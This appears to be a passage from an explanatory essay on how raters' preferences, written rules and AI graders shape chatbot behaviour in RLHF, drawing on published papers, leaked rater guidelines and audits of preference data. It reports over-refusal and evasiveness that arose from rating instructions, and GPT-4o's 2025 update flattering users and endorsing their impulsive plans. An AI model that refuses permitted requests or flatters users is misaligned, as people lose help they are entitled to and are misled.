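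The harmlessness task also made the assistant evasive. Raters tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply at each turn, and training treated the other reply as the better one. This favored flat refusals such as "I can't answer that", which are rarely the more harmful of two replies. The finished assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed the evasiveness on what raters had rewarded, and blamed that on how the researchers had worded and set up the task. Nobody had asked raters whether a refusal was the best way to treat a user, so they may never have thought it was.

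For the follow-up, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under the old instructions, the model trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored far higher on harmlessness in raters' comparisons than the model trained only to be helpful. Under the new instructions the gap shrank considerably, which the researchers attribute to the change of wording. This is among the closest published evidence on what happens when instructions change, but it does not isolate their effect, because Anthropic had also retrained the models and moved from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from the vendor Surge AI.

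Anthropic released about 160,000 of those early comparisons, which reflect any quirks of the few dozen American workers who made them. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

### Rules for raters at DeepMind and Meta

In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a research chatbot for which its researchers had written 23 rules, including a ban on financial advice. Raters tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then judged whether it had. DeepMind used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that a reply breaks a given rule, and combined its output with an ordinary preference score.

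Judging whether Sparrow broke a rule leaves raters less discretion than choosing between two answers. A rater might think a sensible tip about index funds is what a user needs, but if the rule forbids financial advice, an honest rater has to say that Sparrow broke it. Raters contribute attention and ingenuity, but the preference is that of whoever wrote the rule. The rule alone does not show why DeepMind adopted it, which could have been to protect users' savings, to avoid trouble with financial regulators, or both.

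Meta combined rules with ordinary preferences in Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. It collected more than a million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Its safety guidelines listed three areas of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and "unqualified advice", with medicine, finance and law as the examples. The guidelines also described a good reply as one that deals with any immediate safety concern, explains the risks, and then adds further information if possible.

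"Unqualified advice" is an odd name for a harm because it defines the problem as the adviser's lack of credentials, as professional licensing does. A correct maximum dose of a painkiller is equally correct from a chatbot or a pharmacist. The category may be borrowed from law, or it may reflect a reasonable guess that a model without medical training will be wrong more often. Either way, raters who applied it would have passed on its assumption that credentials matter.

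### Turning a rule into a reward without raters

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers replaced the raters who judged harmlessness with a model that applied 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model chooses the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites and some ordinary helpful answers. Of the 182,831 provocative prompts, people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

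In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of replies. An AI grader read the conversation, one principle and the two replies, labelled A and B, and predicted which letter should come next. The researchers turned its probabilities for the two letters into a target:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

The reward model then learned to match *p*. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 points between the two scores, and a target of 0.9 to a gap of about 2.2. Anthropic recorded each human choice simply as a win for one reply, with no degree of preference. When the researchers had the grader reason step by step before answering, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, and training on them made the model's replies more extreme. The researchers solved this by keeping *p* between 0.4 and 0.6. Anthropic therefore decided both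 the grader's criteria and how much its judgments could influence training.

Human raters still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons, because the researchers mixed 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness with the 182,831 AI comparisons. Human raters also judged the finished models.

Bai and colleagues argued that a short list of principles, which anyone can read, is more transparent than tens of thousands of private ratings whose combined effect nobody can grasp. They could also change a model's behaviour by editing the list. When overtrained models began to scold users or reassure them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The replies seemed to improve, although the researchers did not measure this. With human raters, the same correction might have meant collecting new data.

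The transparency is limited because a principle about a wise and friendly person leaves nearly everything to how the grader interprets that description. To find out whether models could judge well, Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 comparisons written by Anthropic's staff, so a high score meant agreement with Anthropic. They admitted that they had picked the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should rework them.

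In its 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, OpenAI gave a more practical reason for moving to AI graders, which was that raters fill gaps in instructions with their own habits. When raters compared replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is of no use to someone in another country. OpenAI's instructions had not covered this, and fixing it would have required new or corrected ratings. OpenAI responded by reducing the raters' role. This is a small, believable example of raters' preferences entering the data against the developer's wishes.

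Rule-based rewards break a policy into short statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgemental about the user". The policy also sets which kind of reply a request should get: a full answer, a plain refusal, or a gentler refusal for subjects such as self-harm. An AI grader estimates the probability φ<sub>*i*</sub> that each statement is true. OpenAI then adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness:

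$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \varphi_i$$

The software sets the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub> so that replies that fit the policy score higher than those that don't. A judgemental refusal loses points even if every rater liked its tone. The first term can still reflect raters' tastes, but on safety questions the second term can override them.

OpenAI went further with deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024 for models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers gave a model the relevant safety policy and had it use the text to reason through requests. An AI judge that also had the policy selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall the rules without being shown them. In a further round of reinforcement learning,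 the judge scored new answers against the policy. Chalkidis notes that the method does not need people to write out the reasoning. Raters have hardly any opportunity to express a preference on the requests the method covers.

### Who writes the rules

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Its staff wrote it, drawing on internal documents that already guided the design of its models. OpenAI said it intended researchers and raters to use the Model Spec as guidelines when creating data for RLHF, and that it would explore how far models could learn from the text directly. Deliberative alignment is one way for models to learn directly from written rules, although the policies it uses are more detailed than the public document. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, but readers can't tell from it which sentences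 became instructions for raters, which became rules for graders and which were never used in training.

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, its commercial chatbot, was published in May 2023 and was mostly a list of principles for an AI grader. The company took them from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot. Under one principle adapted from the Sparrow rules, the grader was to prefer the reply that gave the least impression of medical authority and did not offer medical advice, though general discussion of medicine was allowed.

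The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long essay that explains the company's reasoning as well as its rules. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author, and Joe Carlsmith and other colleagues wrote parts of it. Anthropic also asked outside experts and several Claude models for comments. The company uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including sample conversations, replies and the rankings of possible replies that raters used to provide.

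Both companies have invited some public input into their rules but keep the final decision. Both documents also list legal harm to the company among the things a model should help avoid. So the move from raters to rules doesn't separate a developer's values from its legal caution, because the same people can write both into one text.

### When users' clicks entered the reward

In one case, OpenAI let preferences from outside the company influence a model and then overruled them. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

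In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. It offered this as an early assessment and did not claim to have isolated the cause, because it had made other changes at the same time, each of which looked useful by itself.

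OpenAI did not test the update for flattery before launching it. The automated tests looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The flattering model partly reflected the preferences of users who press feedback buttons, a self-selected group that probably differs from users in general. They were judging one reply at a time, often a reply about themselves, and few of them would have voted for a chatbot that encourages strangers in their worst ideas. But OpenAI had decided to count the clicks and how heavily to weigh them, and it withdrew the resulting model when it disliked it. The episode is good evidence that adding a new group's ratings can change a model's character within one update. It also shows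 that the group has little say in what the developer does next.

### What developers no longer disclose

Nearly all detailed public information about developers' raters dates from 2022. Chalkidis searched the published documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, covering models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. For OpenAI's models after InstructGPT, he found no further information about how the company hires, selects or prepares raters, how it chooses prompts, or what its raters should do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The GPT-4 documents mention additional comparison data without giving the amount.

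Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. The documents list the kinds of task, such as choosing the better of two outputs and trying to provoke unsafe ones, but Chalkidis reports no numbers, demographics or guidelines comparable to those from 2022. Google stated that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". Chalkidis could not establish whether this applies to the people who supply preference data.

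Developers are also vague about who chooses the goals. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflected their own preferences as researchers and, through them, OpenAI's. Chalkidis found that by GPT-5 the stated authority was the company itself, in phrases such as training models "to follow OpenAI's safety policies". He also found that developers rarely say which goal takes priority when two conflict. An outsider trying to explain a refusal about painkillers would need that information most.

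The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies on what they disclose, also suggests that disclosure has declined. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The criteria changed between the two editions, so the size of the fall is less informative than its direction. The index also covers far more than raters.

Chalkidis worries that this silence hides the workers behind the models. A more innocent explanation is that developers may have less to describe, because AI graders have taken over some of the raters' work. But Anthropic's statements show that people were still choosing between outputs for Claude 4, and a developer that relied on only a few raters could easily say so. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because rater guidelines and preference data are expensive to produce and useful to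 rivals. The public can read thousands of words about how OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to behave, but cannot find out how many people rated the latest models' answers, what instructions those people had, or how often the developer discarded their judgements.

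## What leaked guidelines and raters' own accounts show

Journalists have obtained some of the instructions that developers no longer publish, either from raters or from a file that a data vendor left open to the public. The leaks show much more clearly what companies asked raters to do than what any released model learned as a result.

### Project Lily and ChatGPT's manner

The most detailed recent leak concerns ChatGPT. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real users' conversations with the chatbot and rating possible replies, work that OpenAI internally calls Project Lily. He saw their instruction guides, Slack channels and rating system, along with some of the users' prompts, and spoke to a person who works with the contractors.

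A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation, and summarises what the user wants. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that the scale runs from one to seven. Such a rating gives more information than a choice between two answers, though OpenAI could still reduce the ratings to a ranking, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale.

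The summary gives raters an influence over how a request is interpreted, which a simple comparison of replies would hide. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller might want a number, or might have already taken too many tablets and want reassurance. Raters who interpret the request differently will prefer different replies. Some tasks include an overview of the user's past ChatGPT requests, and occasionally where they live, which reduces the guesswork but doesn't remove it.

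The guides describe an excellent reply as accurate, helpful and written in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Raters are supposed to steer ChatGPT away from flattery, emojis, "AI-speak" and presenting itself as human, and towards more restrained, professional language. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may, for example, write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

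Many raters probably enjoy a little flattery and sympathy. Users' thumbs-up ratings had already helped make GPT-4o too agreeable in 2025. Raters who follow a written rule against flattery may therefore be acting against a taste they share with users, and the resulting preference is OpenAI's. The phrase "appropriately warm" leaves much more to the rater's judgment, because it doesn't specify how much warmth is appropriate for, say, a person asking about painkillers in the middle of the night.

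OpenAI's motive is harder to identify. Cox connects the rule on flattery with lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's agreeableness contributed to several suicides, which would make legal risk-avoidance a plausible reason for the rule. But OpenAI had publicly treated flattery as a fault when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and it could have wanted a less flattering product even without the lawsuits.

Project Lily has little bearing on refusals, because under one guide raters escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns" rather than settling them alone. Tom's Hardware adds that they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that at least one other team does. For the painkiller question, a Project Lily rater would judge whether the reply understood the user and addressed them decently. Somebody else would check the dose, and the rater would escalate the task if there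 were any hint of an overdose. This division resembles Coyne's proposal to split a judgement into separate questions with separate raters, although OpenAI may have adopted it simply to make the work easier to manage.

OpenAI's settings also affect whose conversations the raters see. International Business Times reports that OpenAI makes chats on its Free, Plus and Pro plans available for model improvement unless the user opts out, and excludes business and education accounts by default. OpenAI's raters therefore work mostly on questions from individual consumers who never changed the default, many of whom probably don't know the setting exists. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it.

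OpenAI's reported replies to 404 Media dealt mainly with privacy. The company said that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal details before raters see a conversation, but conceded that it can miss some. Two days after the report, two users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about who reads their chats, according to Konnath's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (2026). More important for the question of preferences, the material doesn't identify the model that the ratings train, as The Insider's Russian summary, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, points out, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the guides with a model before and after the raters' work.

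### Surge AI's rules on sensitive subjects

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document, "Updated Safety Guidance", on what a chatbot may and may not answer. Surge AI, a data vendor, had left it on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. Surge recruits raters through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and its clients include Google and OpenAI. Futurism reports that Surge's contractors also work on Anthropic's Claude.

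The guidance opens by telling raters that most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before. It then says that raters who keep marking replies as unsafe when they personally think the replies are fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it".

Unusually, Surge treats a rater's sense that a reply is harmless as a sign of what the rules mean. It does not ask raters to suppress their own views or invite them to follow those views instead of the rules. It gives no comparable advice to raters who find a permitted reply offensive. Its advice about harmless replies suggests that Surge had seen raters apply its rules more strictly than it intended. If so, some over-refusal could come from conscientious raters who disliked a refusal but rewarded it because they wrongly thought the rules required it.

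Many of the rules depend on small differences in wording. A chatbot should refuse "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" by describing in general terms how they avoid security and look for unlocked entrances. It may explain how manufacturers make guns but may not give instructions for making a 3D gun. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell a joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting, because the user could be looking for harmless humour.

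Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in Paris who studies AI and digital labour, told Inc. that what chatbots may acceptably say is a "very murky, gray zone". He also argued that raters have a difficult job because they must work out whether a user is curious or dangerous. Raters can apply the break-in example by looking at the grammar of the question, which partly spares them that guess and makes the ratings more consistent, but a burglar can rephrase the question. Other rules need more interpretation. Chatbots must not encourage harmful illegal behaviour, but Futurism notes that what counts as illegal varies from country to country. Raters in Manila and Texas may therefore have different laws in mind.

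Le Bonniec also objects to a rule that labels claims about AI taking over the world "Unrelated to Safety". He thinks the rule builds into the model a habit of expecting technology to solve problems. It seems at least as likely that the claims got this label because the scheme sorts dangerous content, and reading that machines will take over doesn't put a user in danger. If so, Surge took no position on whether the claims are true.

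The leaked guidance gives raters almost no discretion on medicine. Medical advice is "always prohibited/never allowed", and raters should look for a "punt disclaimer" such as "I am not able to provide medical advice, please consult a healthcare professional". A rater who thought everyone should know the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller would still have to mark down an answer that gave it in full, unless they decided that repeating a number from the packet isn't advice. This is the clearest case among the leaked rules of an instruction that could produce a refusal the rater disagreed with.

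Whether the rule reflects legal risk-avoidance is less clear. The disclaimer reads as if a lawyer might have drafted it, and the rule covers harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, as it would if the aim were to stay out of a regulated profession. But the guidance also generally defers to professional expertise and consensus in science and medicine. A vendor that distrusted its clients' models on medical facts could have written the same rule without thinking about lawsuits.

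Surge took the document down after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative so that models could learn what danger looks like. The age is a weak defence, because Surge had last updated the document on 16 July 2024, a year before Inc. reported on it. The claim about internal research is also hard to reconcile with the introduction, in which Surge told workers what chatbots may now do, but it could still be true if the workers were rating Surge's own experimental models.

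Even if Surge used the guidance on commercial projects, the rules may not have been any client's. Anthropic suggested this about another Surge document, a list of websites that raters could and couldn't use. Its spokesperson said the list was the work of a vendor acting "without our involvement", according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, a summary of Business Insider's report. Companies have a reason to disown an embarrassing file, and Surge declined to comment on this. But if Anthropic's account is right, a vendor can put its own preferences into a model without the developer knowing. A vendor that wants to keep its clients may also guess what would embarrass them and write stricter rules than they would have chosen.

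News reports also give a skewed picture of leaked guidelines. The published examples from the 83 pages concern guns, burglary, jokes about gay people and the end of the world. Editors would have little interest in ordinary advice about formatting or relevance, although raters probably apply it far more often.

### A political instruction at xAI

Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, relying on Business Insider, reports that xAI told internal reviewers to challenge the Grok chatbot's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has repeatedly accused rival companies of "woke" political correctness. The reported instruction closely matches his public views, which explain it far better than raters' tastes or fear of lawsuits would.

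Challenging a response might mean marking it down for its politics, or only checking whether it holds up against objections. Such checks would be good practice if xAI also applied them to conservative topics. Singling out progressive topics makes even these checks lopsided, because reviewers find more faults where they look harder.

Grok is also a rare case in which outsiders measured a released model's politics over time. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions on different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

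The Times attributed the rightward movement to changes in the system prompt rather than to the reviewers' instruction, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. One change told Grok to "be politically incorrect", and the changes often followed Musk's comments on Grok's answers. Some of his interventions led to extreme or offensive statements, and xAI then reversed them. The tests are therefore good evidence that an owner's preferences can influence a public chatbot, but they are poor evidence about RLHF because changing a system prompt requires no ratings. Grok's answers also moved left on social issues, which suggests that Musk got only part of what he wanted even by this direct route.

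### Google's raters and the limits of their knowledge

Most accounts from people who rate answers for Google concern their working conditions, not the values in their guidelines, but those conditions also affect the ratings. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture, two contractors for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports their claims that they were paid as little as $14 an hour and reviewed complicated answers at great speed. A rater in a hurry has to rely on what shows at a glance, such as length, a confident tone or the presence of a disclaimer. Anthropic's early raters, who often chose answers with web links that didn't work, may also have relied on such cues.

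Google's raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, used to be told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge it. In December 2024, TechCrunch, which had seen the new rule, was the first to report that this had changed. Under the new wording, which Android Authority quotes alongside the old, raters should "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They should rate the parts they understand and add a note that the subject is outside their field. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the directive came from Google and GlobalLogic passed it on, so there is little doubt that the rule was Google's.

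Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters could no longer skip a task unless it lacked a large amount of information or had harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass a prompt to someone who knew more about it.

In Coyne's terms, the old rule let raters supply evidence about facts only when they had some. Under the new rule, a rater with no medical training could assess whether an answer about painkillers is clear and polite, but would have to leave the dose unrated. This can work if Google keeps the partial ratings separate and reads the raters' notes. If it averages them with the other ratings, an answer that gives the wrong dose still gets credit for being well written. Google's reply played down the ratings' direct effect, and Engadget also quotes a statement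 that Google's raters "perform a wide range of tasks" across many products. That may well be accurate, but it also means that an outsider can't infer from a bad instruction that Gemini gives bad answers.

Raters who describe their work in public may not be typical. Many raters have signed agreements that forbid it, and those who complain may soon lose their jobs. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic workers on Google projects published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and job security. AFP reports that almost 250 people lost their jobs at the company that September, after several had complained about pay. This doesn't prove retaliation, but it would discourage others from talking. Journalists therefore hear disproportionately from raters who are angry or have already left. Their accounts may be accurate and still give little idea of how common the problems are. The reports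 rest on interviews with a handful of raters. Someone who works with the GlobalLogic raters estimated in The Nation that Google has up to 12,000 AI contractors.

### Raters who do something else

Ratings reflect the preferences in a developer's written rules only if raters can and do follow those rules. One contractor told 404 Media that Project Lily's guidelines change often and have at times contradicted each other. Two equally careful raters could then give opposite verdicts because one had read an older version, and in pooled data their disagreement would look like a difference in values. When two current rules conflict, the rater has to choose between them, so personal preference affects the rating even though the rater is following a rule.

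Some raters also use AI to make their judgements. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. All three said that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost their jobs over it. One claimed that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A former contractor who admitted using AI said they had felt no joy in the work, and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with its "authenticity".

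Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. It described its workers as experts hired for their judgement. None of this shows how much AI-made feedback goes undetected, since a count of dismissals leaves out anyone who was not caught.

On OpenAI's projects, a second layer of contractors reviews the raters' work. These reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or even Grammarly. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would help cheaters avoid detection, but this also makes it hard for an honest rater with a stiff prose style to rebut the accusation. Because most of these clues concern writing, a rater who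 asked a chatbot which reply was better, waited a few minutes and then wrote the critique unaided would probably pass.

A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the rest of the remark, that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". This account comes from one anonymous person, and Cox doesn't link the sabotage to any particular model.

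The contractor's doubt is mostly justified, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose careful raters choose a full answer about painkillers over a cautious one 55% of the time, and a tenth of all ratings come from people who don't do the job properly. The score gap below is the full answer's lead under the Bradley-Terry formula when training uses only this pair.

| What the other tenth do | Choices for the full answer | Score gap |
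|---|---|---|
| Rate as carefully as everyone else | 55% | 0.20 |
| Choose at random | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Pick the answer they think is worse | 54% | 0.16 |
| Copy a chatbot that always picks the cautious answer | 49.5% | −0.02 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the leading answer's margin but don't reverse it. Saboteurs whose real opinions divide in the same way as everyone else's also shrink the margin, but they would have to supply more than half of the ratings to change the winner. Raters who copy a chatbot do more damage because their errors all favor the same answer. In this example, if a tenth of raters copy a chatbot, a narrow majority for the full answer becomes a narrow majority for the cautious one.

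The chatbot the raters copied would have learned its caution in earlier training, perhaps by the same company under older guidelines. If the company had since relaxed its rules on medicine, the new ratings could still reflect its old policy, recorded as the preference of human raters.

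## What experiments and audits of rating data show

Leaked guidelines show what companies ask raters to do, but raters' own accounts show that some don't follow them. To measure what raters choose, researchers rely on the few preference datasets that developers and universities have released. Most of these datasets record the answers and which one the rater preferred, but not why, so researchers have to infer the reasons from patterns in the choices or run their own experiments.

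### Where written principles run out

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often written principles settle which of two answers is better and how often the rater has to decide. They took the concept of discretion from legal theory, in which judges have discretion when rules conflict or don't cover a case.

Buyl and colleagues studied 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from researchers at Peking University. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drafted rules for a chatbot with public input. The statements include being as helpful as possible, protecting free speech and not appearing to give official professional advice. For each comparison, GPT-4o judged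 which answer followed each statement better, or whether neither did.

In the painkiller example, helpfulness favours the full answer, while the rule on professional advice favours sending the user to a pharmacist. Buyl and colleagues call this a *conflict*, which the rater has to resolve. They call it a *consensus* if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, so the rater has nothing to decide. They call it *indifference* if no principle favours either answer, so the rater can choose on any grounds.

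Conflicts made up 15–20% of the comparisons. Buyl and colleagues call the raters' discretion excessive, but their most striking figures concern what raters did when the principles agreed. They define *arbitrariness* as

$$\frac{\text{consensus pairs in which the rater chose the answer the principles opposed}}{\text{all consensus pairs}}$$

For Anthropic's raters this was 28.9%. For the PKU raters it was 14.4% when they gave an overall preference, 20.0% when they judged only helpfulness and 14.0% when they judged only safety.

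"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for this, because the raters never saw the 21 principles and Anthropic had let them interpret "harmless" largely as they saw fit. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if GPT-4o marks the other 20 as irrelevant, and its verdicts are sometimes odd. In one published example, a user says that some people will be rich and some poor because that is how America works. One reply distinguishes inequality of wealth from inequality of opportunity, and the other asks whether a class hierarchy is really inevitable. GPT-4o rated the second reply better at avoiding professional advice, although neither gives any. It rated the first reply better on five other principles, so the pair counted as a conflict. Without those five verdicts, a rater's preference for the first reply would have counted as arbitrary.

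Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even one principle can require discretion and that relying on GPT-4o could favour that model's perspective. Part of the 28.9% also probably reflects ordinary inconsistency, since Anthropic's raters and researchers often disagreed about which reply was better.

### Whether models copy raters' priorities

When two principles conflict, the rater's choice shows which one won. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle beat each of the others and gave every principle *c* a weight *w*<sub>*c*</sub>, chosen so that

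$$P(c \text{ beats } c') \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of answers, so when two principles conflict, the one with the higher weight should usually win.

Anthropic's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle took priority in all of its conflicts with others. Anthropic had asked the raters about harm in this part of the data, so the ranking reflects that question as well as their values. The low rank of helpfulness therefore doesn't mean that they disliked helpful chatbots.

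Buyl and colleagues compared two sets of priorities by calculating, roughly, the share of pairs of principles that the two sets rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, unrelated rankings about 50%, and reversed rankings 100%. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train two small chatbots with RLHF. They also tested three commercial chatbots. The table gives each model's difference from the human raters, with standard errors of roughly three to eight points.

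| Model | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B chatbot, before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B chatbot, after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B chatbot, before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B chatbot, after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
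| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models matched the raters' priorities fairly well. On Anthropic's data, they went against a consensus about 22% of the time, less often than the raters did, perhaps because training had again averaged out individual lapses. But the chatbots trained with those reward models moved no closer to the raters' priorities.

If this were true of RLHF in general, raters' priorities would reach the reward model but be lost in the last step of training. The test doesn't establish that, because Buyl and colleagues asked the chatbots to say which of two answers was better, whereas reinforcement learning had trained them to write answers. A chatbot could learn to write what raters like and still be a poor judge of other people's text. A better test would compare what the chatbots wrote before and after training.

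There is no particular reason for the commercial chatbots to match these raters, whose choices may have played little or no part in training them. But all three chatbots tended to rank supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. Three companies with different raters would be unlikely to arrive at this similarity by chance. Similar company policies or training text could explain it, and so could GPT-4o's role in deciding which answer each principle favoured.

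### Ratings without a settled preference

Raters who disagree with a list of principles might at least be expressing their own values, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect any settled view. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. Survey researchers use the term *non-attitudes* for answers from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot, called a *constructed preference*, from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording can produce a different answer.

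Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets in which the same people had scored similar items. PRISM contains scores for chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful users' requests are, both on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

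There is some reason to doubt the PRISM total. Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average. But in 44 inconsistent cases where the prompt and the reply were identical, the average difference was only 35.

Those 44 cases are more persuasive than the totals. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, possibly because such a reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a real opinion that hadn't settled. They selected the cases for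 being inconsistent, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also used the subject of the exchange to classify each case, so erratic scores for greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes.

PluriHarms examined three pairs of requests that it treated as equivalent in meaning. A person's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave zero to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might well read the first request as sabotage and the second as engineering.

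The most consequential result is that raters with below-median inconsistency scored requests 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average harm scores rose.

They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the pooled verdict towards permissiveness. But the link between consistency and severity may come partly from how raters use the scale. A person who gives almost every request 95 or 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points, while a person who uses the whole scale has many chances to be. If so, removing inconsistent raters also removes some of the people who were making distinctions.

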